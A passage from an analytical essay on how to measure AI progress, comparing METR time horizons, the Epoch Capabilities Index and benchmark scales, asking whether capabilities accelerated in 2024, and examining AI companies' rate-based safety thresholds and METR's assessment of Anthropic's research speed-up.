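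To check that the bend was not due to chance, Nguyen and Fithian repeatedly fitted their models to about four fifths of the task families and predicted results on the rest. They also tested a more elaborate model that allows tasks of equal length to differ in difficulty. Both models beat the straight-line version on all 12 accuracy measures. Much of the improvement came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, roughly the GPT-4 generation. For most individual systems, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance, so the evidence comes mainly from pooling all 26 systems.

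The bend changes that generation's time horizons considerably but has little effect on its estimated progress in ability. Nguyen and Fithian took the abilities (α) from the more elaborate model and shifted and stretched them to match METR's log horizons as closely as possible. The two series were then almost identical, with an R² of 0.996. METR's log horizons were closer to these abilities than to the time horizons from the more elaborate model.

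This happens because each ability estimate uses a system's results on all the tasks, so a flat stretch in one part of the range has limited influence on the estimate. METR's straight line therefore appears to measure ability in log-odds well, even where it converts ability into minutes poorly. The steady growth in log horizons remains after the correction if the vertical axis shows ability, but multiplying the horizon in minutes by a given factor no longer represents the same amount of progress everywhere.

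Longer tasks could bring another such bend. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to expect difficulty to keep rising almost linearly with log time beyond 30 hours, the length of the longest tasks. Even within the current range, METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the times for the rest.

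## The apparent acceleration of 2024

METR's time horizons come mostly from software tasks. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) covers a wider range of tasks, combining scores from about 40 benchmarks into a single number for each model. Both measures have risen faster since 2024, roughly when the first reasoning models came out. People disagree about whether AI progress itself sped up or whether newer and sharper tests made steady progress look faster.

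### How the ECI joins benchmarks together

The index uses the formula given earlier, score = σ(α(C − D)), so a model scores 50% when its capability C equals the benchmark's difficulty D. The slope α is the benchmark's discrimination, or how sharply scores rise with capability. Solved for capability, the formula becomes

C = D + ln(p/(1 − p))/α,

where p is the model's score. The capability gap between two models is therefore their gap in log-odds divided by the slope.

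Two benchmarks can be placed on the same scale if some models have taken both. Suppose an easy benchmark has a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, and models P and Q score 88% and 95% on it. Their capabilities are then about 2 and 3. On a harder benchmark they score 12% and 27%, which is about −2 and −1 in log-odds, so its slope must be 1 and its difficulty 4. If a newer model, R, scores 73% on the harder benchmark, its capability is 5. R would score over 99% on the easy benchmark, only a few points more than Q, but the capability gap between R and Q is twice the gap between Q and P.

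Many such links let the index follow progress for years, even though each benchmark separates models only over a limited range. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They estimated each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty and slope together, choosing the values that best reproduced the scores. The calculation doesn't use release dates, so any trend over time comes from the scores.

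Epoch AI has since changed the units, setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. To explain the slope, its *Methodology* compares WeirdML, in which models write machine-learning code for unusual tasks, with the ARC-AGI puzzles, which have the same difficulty of 145.4.

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
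| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

If the best models gain 15 ECI points a year, their scores on ARC-AGI rise from 20% to 80% in about ten months, while the same rise on WeirdML takes more than two years. Someone looking only at raw scores could mistake the steeper rise on ARC-AGI for unusually fast progress. ECI corrects for this if it estimates the benchmarks' slopes correctly.

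### The bend in April 2024

Ho and colleagues looked for a change of pace by fitting two connected straight lines to the capabilities of the best models since 2023, with the meeting point estimated from the data. The lines met in April 2024. The pace was 0.352 units a year before then and 0.689 after, a 1.95-fold increase. Under the paper's rule, an acceleration counts as detected only if the pace more than doubles, so this increase fell just short.

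The test also gives many false alarms. When Ho and colleagues ran it on artificial data with no acceleration, it detected one 38% of the time on average, with a range of 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. They recommend using it to flag possible accelerations, which then need other evidence.

The acceleration also appears in longer records, though its size varies. When Ho and colleagues added the sparse data from before 2023, they found a 1.7-fold acceleration in mid-2024. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, which extends the record back to December 2021, reports gains of about 8 ECI points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards, but advises caution about estimates from before 2023. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports a 90% acceleration in the ECI and, in October 2024, a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizon.

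The size of the acceleration depends on where the record starts, because progress was unusually slow in the year before the bend. Ho and colleagues estimate GPT-4's capability at 1.60 and that of Claude 3 Opus, released a year later in March 2024, at 1.67. Their estimate for GPT-5, released 17 months after that, is 2.65. Measured from GPT-4, the pace rose about tenfold, from 0.07 to 0.69 units a year. The fitted pace before the bend is much higher than 0.07, at 0.352, presumably because it includes the jump from earlier models to GPT-4. Marcus published his MMLU plot at the end of this slow year, almost exactly when the fitted lines meet.

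April 2024 is also five months before OpenAI released o1-preview, so reasoning models can't have caused a bend on that date. But the date may be slightly too early, because two connected lines can't show a sudden jump, and the best fit to a jump in September would place the bend somewhat before it. Epoch AI found that since September 2024 the best ECI score has risen in a straight line by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. That would mean progress sped up once and has been steady since.

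### Four measures and eight curves

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tested this more thoroughly, using four measures of progress. Two were the ECI and the logarithm of METR's time horizon. The other two came from applying item response theory to answers on several mathematics tests and to results from a newer version of WeirdML.

They fitted eight curves to each measure:

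- a single straight line
- separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models
- a line with at most one bend
- five curves that accelerate in different ways, from a slight upward bend to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date

A more flexible curve almost always fits past data better, so the researchers judged the curves by their forecasts. For the ECI, they first fitted each curve to results up to June 2024 and predicted the later ones. They then added the later results one at a time, refitting the curves and forecasting again after each addition. The main criterion, chosen in advance, was the typical error over the six months after each cutoff.

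| Measure | First cutoff | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ECI | June 2024 | Acceleration |
| Log time horizon | January 2024 | Acceleration |
| Mathematics index | September 2024 | Acceleration |
| WeirdML index | January 2025 | Steady |

Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models forecast best across the three measures that showed acceleration. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. Several of the accelerating curves also forecast well, so Epoch AI could not determine the exact growth rate.

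The researchers also checked whether more frequent releases could make progress look faster. They repeated the analysis with only the main numbered models from three companies, and with daily values that filled the gaps between record-setting models. Their main conclusions stayed the same.

The choice of curves makes this a better test for acceleration than for slowing. None of the five curved candidates could bend downward. Only the separate lines and the line with one bend could show a slowdown, and they did well because the later line was steeper.

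The scales matter too, because the researchers fitted the curves to log time horizons and to abilities inferred from scores. In the "exponential" candidate for time horizons, the logarithm itself therefore grows exponentially. An acceleration in log minutes is also an acceleration in minutes, by the condition for a reversal given earlier. But the same results could favour a straight line on a scale that compresses the upper part of the range. Forecasting tests can compare curves on a given scale, but they can't show that the scale has equal intervals.

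### How the S-curve sets the intervals

The August 2026 forum essay that questioned METR's minutes makes a similar objection to the ECI. Its author argues that the size of an ECI interval comes from the assumed link function, the S-shaped curve that converts capability into a score. With a logistic curve and a slope of 1, scores of 50%, 73%, 88% and 95% are about one unit apart. If scores instead rose linearly with capability up to 100%, the same steps would be 23, 15 and 7 points, making the last less than a third the size of the first.

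The benchmark data don't show which of these two shapes is right, because both fit about equally well. Ho and colleagues found an R² of 0.864 for the logistic curve and 0.868 for the straight line cut off at 0% and 100%.

The essayist doubts that replacing one shared curve with another would change the overall picture much, and notes that ECI scores correlate at about 0.97 with the models' rank order. But two scales can correlate this closely even if only one of them shows progress accelerating. A series that doubles its pace halfway through, for example, still has a correlation of 0.99 with a straight line.

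Even closely related scales can differ on which jump between GPT models was larger. Ho and colleagues found that ECI-type capabilities predict log time horizons well, with an R² of 0.85. Yet their longer record puts an early GPT-3 model at 1.01, GPT-4 at 1.62 and GPT-5 at 2.61, which makes the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5 about 1.6 times as large as the one before it. On METR's scale, the later jump was slightly smaller than the earlier one. Ho and colleagues warn that their estimates for the oldest models are especially unreliable.

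The essay's more serious objection is to the assumption that all benchmarks follow the same curve, differing only in slope and difficulty. There is little reason to expect this of chess puzzles, science questions and programming tasks. If each benchmark could have its own rising curve of any shape, the scores would determine only the order of the models. One could then count each unit above about 1.7 as half a unit, adjust the benchmarks' curves to match, and fit the same scores with no bend in 2024.

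Epoch AI's *FAQ*, by contrast, calls the ECI scale linear, so that "in theory" a 10-point gain is equally impressive anywhere on it, and treats a change in slope as a change in the speed of progress. But it adds that other things people care about may not be linear in ECI. When the index came out, for example, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon.

### Sharper benchmarks

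The essayist also found that benchmarks released from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as older ones. The fitting method penalises large values, which pulls the slopes toward zero. Without that penalty, the newer slopes are about twice as steep.

The essay suggests that this could make steady progress look like an acceleration. Suppose capability rises by 0.5 units a year and the best models move from benchmarks with a slope of 1 to benchmarks with a slope of 2. Their log-odds gains double, from 0.5 to 1 a year. If the index still used a slope of 1 for the new benchmarks, it would show capability rising by 1 unit a year instead of 0.5.

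But the index estimates a separate slope for each benchmark, using models tested on both old and new ones. With the correct slope of 2, it would still give 0.5 units a year. Sharper benchmarks therefore cause a false acceleration only if the index underestimates their slopes. If their slopes are really twice those of the old benchmarks but the index estimates them at only 1.5 times, it overstates later progress by a third. Correcting that error would reduce the 1.95-fold acceleration to about 1.5-fold. This calculation probably exaggerates the effect, because many models were tested on a mixture of old and new benchmarks. The essayist also considers the penalty too mild to matter much.

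The difference in slopes may be partly an artifact of the data. Most of the models in the index are recent and score near the maximum on older benchmarks, where the slope is hard to estimate. The essayist acknowledges this and calls the evidence "far from conclusive".

A change in the skills tested is harder to correct for. Many benchmarks released since 2024 test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which are the strengths of reasoning models. For example, knowledge might improve by one unit a year throughout, while reasoning improves by one unit a year until 2024 and two units a year afterwards. If the older benchmarks test knowledge and the newer ones test reasoning, both sets show the same pace until 2024. After that, the best models have reached the maximum score on the knowledge benchmarks, so the index follows the reasoning benchmarks and its pace doubles. If the new benchmarks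 had tested knowledge instead, the pace would have stayed the same.

In this example, the acceleration in reasoning is real, but it is a mistake to call it an acceleration of general capability. Epoch AI similarly warns that progress may not have sped up as much where answers are harder to check. The three accelerating measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and use the results for reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards success.

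Ho and colleagues tested a related worry, that developers improve their models mainly on the benchmarks they report. They compared benchmarks that major developers had reported with benchmarks that none of them had, using only those created in 2024 or later. Capabilities were 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, equivalent to between two and three months of progress, but the difference could be due to chance. This is some evidence against selective improvement, but both groups of benchmarks were new, so the comparison can't show whether new benchmarks favour reasoning models.

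### Why WeirdML did not accelerate

Epoch AI suggests that the trend on WeirdML stayed steady because the benchmark gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. The essayist treats WeirdML as an informal control for the discrimination argument because it is a single benchmark with a low slope and its trend shows no bend.

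WeirdML's low slope alone should not hide an acceleration as large as the ECI's. Near the middle of WeirdML's range, each ECI point corresponds to about two percentage points, so an increase from 8 to 15 ECI points a year would raise the pace from about 16 to 30 percentage points a year. The bigger problem is that Epoch AI had only about one year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, too little to rule out a change of pace.

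The mathematics index provides some evidence against the discrimination argument, because its researchers estimated the slope of every question separately. The essayist replies that only one of its main components, MATH Level 5, dates from before 2024. That test's slope is 30% to 40% lower than those of the later components, and the bend in the mathematics index looks smaller than the one in the ECI. The essayist admits that this pattern may not be real.

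### Single steps and long tasks

According to the essay, METR's task suite also combines different sets of tasks. The easiest quarter or so consists mainly of short, single-step software actions, and most of the rest comes from HCAST, the collection of longer tasks. The share of tasks that models solved rose faster once it passed about 25%, roughly where the short tasks give way to HCAST.

Long tasks could separate models more sharply because mistakes accumulate. A model that succeeds at each of n independent steps with probability p completes the whole task with probability pⁿ. The next table shows a model whose log-odds of success on a single step rise by 1 each year.

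| Year | Success on one step | Success on ten steps | Yearly gain in log-odds on ten steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 73% | 4% | |
| 1 | 88% | 28% | 2.1 |
| 2 | 95% | 62% | 1.4 |
| 3 | 98% | 83% | 1.1 |

Progress on single steps slows from 15 percentage points in the first year to 7 in the second and 3 in the third, while progress on ten-step tasks goes from 24 to 33 to 22. Someone who measured single steps in the first year and ten-step tasks in the second would see an acceleration, in both percentage points and log-odds, even though the model's underlying improvement was steady.

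The difference in sharpness depends on how often the model succeeds. A small gain in log-odds on one step is multiplied by

n(1 − p)/(1 − pⁿ)

on the full task. For ten steps, this factor is 2.3 when the model completes 10% of the tasks, 1.3 at 50% and 1.05 at 90%. Long tasks are therefore much sharper than single steps only while models usually fail them. This also means that their scores do not follow a logistic curve exactly, which supports the essayist's doubts about using one shape for every benchmark.

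Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) used the same mechanism to explain "emergent" abilities, which seem to appear suddenly when language models reach a certain size. They argued that many of these jumps came from counting an answer as correct only if every part was right. For GPT-3 models doing arithmetic, a measure that gave credit for nearly correct answers showed gradual improvement instead. The jump still matters to someone who needs the whole sum to be right, but it doesn't necessarily mean the model suddenly gained a new ability.

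However, this mechanism alone does not produce an acceleration in METR's time horizon. If a model gets each step right with probability p, the longest task it completes half the time has ln 0.5/ln p steps, or roughly 0.69/(1 − p) when errors are rare. That length roughly doubles when the error rate per step halves, from about 14 steps at 95% reliability to about 27 at 97.5%. If the error rate halves at a steady pace, the log of the time horizon also rises at a steady pace.

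The essay's argument about METR therefore depends on how METR combines the two kinds of task. If a model's success falls more gradually across the short tasks than across the long ones, the slope of the single curve fitted to both has to be a compromise. Oddly, in the essay's example, changing the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeds at every short task it had failed lowers its 50% horizon by about 25%, because the fitted curve becomes steeper and crosses 50% at a shorter task length.

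This shows a weakness in the method, but the effect is modest. A 25% reduction is about 0.4 of a doubling, whereas horizons grew by roughly six doublings between the late-2023 version of GPT-4 and Opus 4.6. To explain the acceleration, the distortion would have to change over time, since the same percentage error in every model's horizon would leave the pace unchanged. Nguyen and Fithian's flexible model is mildly reassuring because it produced abilities almost identical to METR's log horizons. But it uses the same slope for short and long tasks, so it doesn't test this objection.

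### Telling an acceleration from an artefact

A commenter on the essay defended the ECI by noting that it agrees closely with METR's horizons. The essayist accepted that this supports the ranking of models, but not the size of the gaps between them. If both measures moved from single-step to multi-step tests at about the same time, they could share a distortion. Another commenter said that people who work on these measures already agree with most of the criticism.

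A third commenter asked what test could prove the essay wrong and proposed three:

- refitting the ECI with other link functions
- scoring each model only on benchmarks that already existed when it came out
- letting a benchmark's slope differ between models released before and after it

The essayist expected the acceleration to persist under a different link function and to shrink only slightly with older benchmarks. According to the essayist, such results would not prove the acceleration real, because the shift toward reasoning might remain, but if the acceleration disappeared, that would be strong evidence that it was an artefact.

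Researchers could test the effect of the change in skills more directly by estimating how old and new benchmarks relate using only non-reasoning models, then checking whether reasoning models follow the same relationship. If reasoning models do better on the new benchmarks than their scores on the old ones predict, part of the acceleration comes from the change in skills tested. If they also improve faster on older benchmarks that are not yet saturated, the acceleration is broader. For METR's suite, the simplest check is to plot success on the HCAST tasks alone. A bend in that plot could not come from the transition between short and long tasks.

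The best evidence would come from a fixed test with scores from before and after April 2024, none of them too near its floor or ceiling. GPQA Diamond fits that description fairly well. In log-odds corrected for guessing, the best score on it rose by 0.88 in the year to March 2024 and by an average of 1.70 a year over the next two years. That is a 1.9-fold acceleration, almost the same as the ECI's. But this calculation starts from the original GPT-4's score of 36%. If it starts from the June 2023 version's 31%, which is about ten questions lower, the early pace is about 2.1 a year and the acceleration disappears.

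## How to decide which scale to trust

Models made less progress on GPQA Diamond in the year to March 2026 than in the year before when measured in percentage points or log-odds, but more when measured in log error or odds. Anyone who calls that year slow or fast needs a reason to prefer one scale. Participants in the disputes over chess, time horizons and capability indices have offered several reasons, and each can be tested on a case where the scales disagreed.

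### Scales fixed by practice

Felten answered that a field often already has a natural measure, such as Elo ratings in chess or error rates in image recognition. Using the established measure guards against choosing a scale to win an argument.

The answer works less well for ImageNet. The contest's organisers ranked programs by top-5 error, so by Felten's rule the error rate is the natural measure. But that custom doesn't determine how to compare improvements. The 2015 drop from 6.7% to 3.6% can be counted as a gain of 3.1 points or as nearly a halving. From 2012 to 2015, progress slowed when measured in points but sped up when measured in halvings.

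### Units with a meaning of their own

Lizka prefers units that mean something outside the test, such as METR's time horizons, the profits an AI agent earns, and how much faster people work with AI help. Lizka also accepts Elo ratings, because winning is part of the game itself. Lizka distrusts scores that measure the share of a mixed set of tasks solved, such as those on GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam, because whoever picks the tasks decides which improvements change the score most.

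A gain of 20 percentage points on FrontierMath, a set of 300 hard mathematics problems, means 60 more solved problems. The model may have become much better at mathematics, or it may have learned one skill that 60 similar problems required. It can even be unclear which of two models is better. Lizka mentions two Gemini 3 models, one of which seemed to solve about 60% of these problems and 5% of a harder extra set, while the other solved about 40% and 20%.

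METR's time horizon is a good test of Lizka's preference. A minute of human work is as meaningful a unit as any in this field, yet the horizon's growth accelerated when measured in minutes and was steady when measured in doublings. The meaning of the unit therefore doesn't settle which description applies to ability, although it does settle the matter for an employer who only wants to know how many hours of paid work each success replaces. Win rates leave a similar choice, since the latest gain on GDPval was the smallest so far in percentage points but doubled the odds.

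Lizka also doubts that combining many benchmarks removes the distortions. Benchmarks resemble one another, so twenty that show the same trend may provide only about as much evidence as three independent ones. Designers also want tests that distinguish current models, so an index could fill up with tasks near the levels where those models cluster. Lizka is somewhat more hopeful about comparing several narrow benchmarks and checking them against others that developers have not tried to improve on.

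### Order without size

The August 2026 forum essay takes the stricter view that benchmark scores can show that one model is better than another, but not by how much. Order alone is still enough to identify a standstill on the Connections puzzles. Two later versions of GPT-4o failed to improve on GPT-4 Turbo, so every scale that keeps the models in order shows a standstill for this group.

The order of the scores alone can't show whether the jump from GPT-4 Turbo to o1-preview's 87.1% was larger than the earlier one from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4 Turbo. The later jump was larger in percentage points and in log-odds. It was smaller as a ratio, because o1-preview scored about three times as high as GPT-4 Turbo, while GPT-4 Turbo scored about seven times as high as GPT-3.5 Turbo.

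In any series of record scores, each gain starts where the last one ended, so two successive gains never cover the same stretch of the scale. A change of scale can always make the smaller gain the larger one by stretching one part and compressing the other. If the scores only rank results, they can show that progress has stopped, but not that it has slowed or accelerated.

Comparisons over the same range of scores are safer. If one developer's models take a year to go from 40% to 60% and another's take six months, the second developer covers that range faster on every scale. Lizka accepts such comparisons, including how many months one group of models lags behind another.

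The essay does not take the strictest position, because people can often rank gaps roughly without measuring them. Few would dispute that the United States and North Korea are further apart in democracy than Iceland and the United States. On that view, an acceleration that appears on every plausible scale deserves some belief, even though it could disappear on a contrived one.

### Straight lines and good forecasts

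Epoch AI keeps the curve that best predicts results that were not used to fit it. This test can rule out curves that describe the data poorly. On GPQA Diamond, for example, the exponential curve's prediction had passed 100% by early 2026, while the logistic curve stayed close to the actual scores.

But this compares curves, and the winning curve can be redrawn on any scale. If scores are corrected for guessing, a logistic curve in the scores is a straight line in log-odds and an exponential in odds. All three versions make the same forecasts, just as Elo and ExpElo do in chess, so a better forecast can't show which scale has equal units. The scale can still affect the forecast through how the curve is fitted, as it did when measuring errors in minutes gave the newest models most of the influence.

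A straight line doesn't show that a scale is right either, because any series that always rises can be made straight. The best GPQA Diamond scores at yearly intervals were 36%, 47%, 80% and 94.4%. If we label these scores 0, 1, 2 and 3 and fill in the values between them smoothly, progress is exactly one unit a year. In general, if the score at time t is f(t) and f always rises, the inverse function f⁻¹ turns each score into the date on which the curve reached it, so the series becomes f⁻¹(f(t)) = t.

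A straight line is more informative if the scale was chosen beforehand and also straightens data that weren't used to choose it. The logarithm of the time horizon comes closer to meeting these conditions, since it has no adjustable parameters and gave a roughly straight line over six years. That regularity is useful for forecasting, but it doesn't mean that going from two seconds to four is the same gain in ability as going from two hours to four.

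The forum essay compares measures of AI progress to early thermometers. Mercury and alcohol don't expand in exactly the same way, so equal steps on a mercury thermometer were slightly unequal on an alcohol one. Physicists resolved this only after long work on both instruments and theory. Measures of AI differ far more, since the same progress can be a straight line on one and an exponential on another, and no comparable theory of capability exists.

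### A safety threshold defined by a rate

The choice of scale matters in practice where AI companies have promised extra precautions if progress speeds up by a certain factor. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the wording at three companies. The April 2026 version of Anthropic's policy has two conditions. The company must "observe or expect double the rate of progress in AI aggregate capabilities", compared with progress without significant help from AI. It must also be plausible that automated research, rather than more staff or computing power, is responsible for much of the doubling.

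Anthropic explains "double" as two years of baseline progress in one year. Its example uses effective compute, which is the computing power used in training multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. If each normally triples in a year, effective compute grows ninefold, and double the rate would mean 81-fold growth, which is a doubling on a logarithmic scale. On a linear scale, steady ninefold growth would make each year's gain nine times the last, so progress would cross the threshold without any change in the growth rate.

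A later version, in force from July 2026, sets a more specific baseline. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports that it requires progress to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. Epoch AI's index rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before, so the multiple depends heavily on which period serves as the baseline.

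OpenAI defines its threshold in model generations. The threshold is met if AI brings an improvement like the one from o1 to o3 in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeps up that pace for several months. Someone still has to judge whether a later improvement is as large as that one. Google DeepMind's policy refers only to progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" and gives no number.

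### Fitting the baseline

Anterola and colleagues propose the same minimum for all three companies, progress at five times the trend rate for three months. That produces twelve months of extra progress, the same as a year at double the trend rate. They measure progress with the ECI because, by May 2026, leading models could already complete nearly all of METR's tasks. In November, a METR update on public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also reported that capabilities were getting harder to measure.

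The method fits a straight line to a company's scores over a fixed period and calls its slope r₀. The pace of a new model is

r = (C₂ − C₁)/(t₂ − t₁),

where C₁ and C₂ are the scores of an earlier leading model and the new one, and t₁ and t₂ are their release dates. The test is whether r/r₀ reaches five. The baseline period has to stay fixed. If the pace rose by 40% every year and the baseline were always the previous year, the ratio would remain 1.4 indefinitely, although after three years progress would be 2.7 times as fast as at the start.

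Anterola and colleagues tried this on Claude Mythos Preview, using scores from Anthropic's own version of the index. The score rose from 122 to 138 in the 357 days between Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and from 145 to 161 in the 134 days between Claude Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview. Both gains were 16 points, so r/r₀ was 357/134, or 2.66. This is well below five, but above the factor of two in Anthropic's policy. It means the 134 days brought about seven months more progress than they would have at the earlier rate.

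The comparison assumes that 16 points mean the same at both levels. The next table shows the ratio on other scales. Its last row uses Epoch AI's early estimate that 5 points correspond to one doubling of the time horizon, which is only a rough guide for Anthropic's version of the index.

| Scale | Pace of Mythos Preview relative to baseline |
| --- | --- |
| Index points | 2.7 |
| Logarithm of the index | 2.3 |
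| Logarithm of the index after subtracting 100 | 1.5 |
| Time horizon in minutes | about 65 |

Anterola and colleagues suggest taking logarithms when a score grows exponentially. They don't do so for the ECI, which has risen roughly in a straight line. Doing so would be unwise, as the two logarithmic rows show, because the index has no natural zero. Subtracting 100 from every score leaves the comparison in points unchanged but changes the ratio of the logarithms from 2.3 to 1.5. In minutes, most of the 65-fold increase would have occurred even if the index had gained points at a steady pace.

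A threshold of this kind therefore makes sense only on a scale where the baseline was roughly straight. On such a scale, it can show that progress has departed from its earlier trend, even if the points don't represent equal amounts of capability. Anterola and colleagues point out that the method also detects changes late, because a new model's score reflects research done before that model could contribute to research.

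### What METR and Anthropic measured

In November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks 1.9 times as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). The published measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the capability index. The 95% range for this main estimate was 1.5 to 2.8, and other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

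When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that the index might have scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. The estimate also depends on which Anthropic models are included. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos with no other change in pace. Including recent internal models raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 and, in Mowshowitz's view, makes that reading untenable.

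All of METR's figures suggest some acceleration, but not all of them suggest a doubling. For progress to have stayed steady, each AECI point gained since October 2025 would have to represent about half as much progress as an earlier point. The scores alone can't rule this out. METR also had other evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Much of the redacted evidence could be interpreted in several ways.

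METR also criticised Anthropic's August risk report, in which Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, describes a less certain private version. Its central estimate was just under two, which Anthropic thought more likely too high than too low, though it also considered an overall factor above two plausible. Using the private figures, METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 on one leading indicator and argued that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

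METR worked from Anthropic's own figures, so the choice of scale did not cause this disagreement. METR objected to how the company had described a number just below the cutoff. The uncertainty in such estimates is far larger than the difference between 1.97 and 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. In May, METR (2026) had made a different complaint, that the argument in the February risk report relied partly on a survey METR considered too small and poorly framed.

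Anthropic's own statements in November differed for another reason. On 9 November, the company said in its report on Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not consider this model to have met the threshold. The next day, it announced in a stock-market filing that Anthropic had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of ...". Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research. The policy allows for this because it covers progress that the company either observes or expects. The filing's sentence on the threshold does not specify a scale for the "overall rate of progress".

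### Twice as fast at what

The policy also distinguishes doubling the rate of progress from doubling researchers' productivity. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, uses a simple model to show how much the two can differ. In the policy's example, computing power and algorithms each contribute a tripling a year, which makes 9-fold growth. Doubling the rate of progress would make it 81-fold. If computing power still triples each year, algorithms must improve 27-fold, which is three triplings instead of one, so algorithmic progress must be three times as fast.

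Researchers need computing power for experiments as well as their own labour. If the two matter equally, the speed of algorithmic progress depends on the square root of labour, so tripling the speed takes nine times as much labour. Allowing for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's share in it, Cotra estimates a four- to ninefold increase in labour. Good ideas also become harder to find as research speeds up, so Cotra's guess for the present increase is about tenfold, close to the twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic staff informally report.

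Doubling labour has a much smaller effect in the same model, making algorithmic progress about 1.4 times as fast and overall progress only 1.2 times as fast. Kwa (2026) started from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Assuming the code was of similar quality, Kwa inferred that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output, though others at METR disagree. Even if Kwa is right, doubling effective output would fall well short of the doubling in Anthropic's policy.
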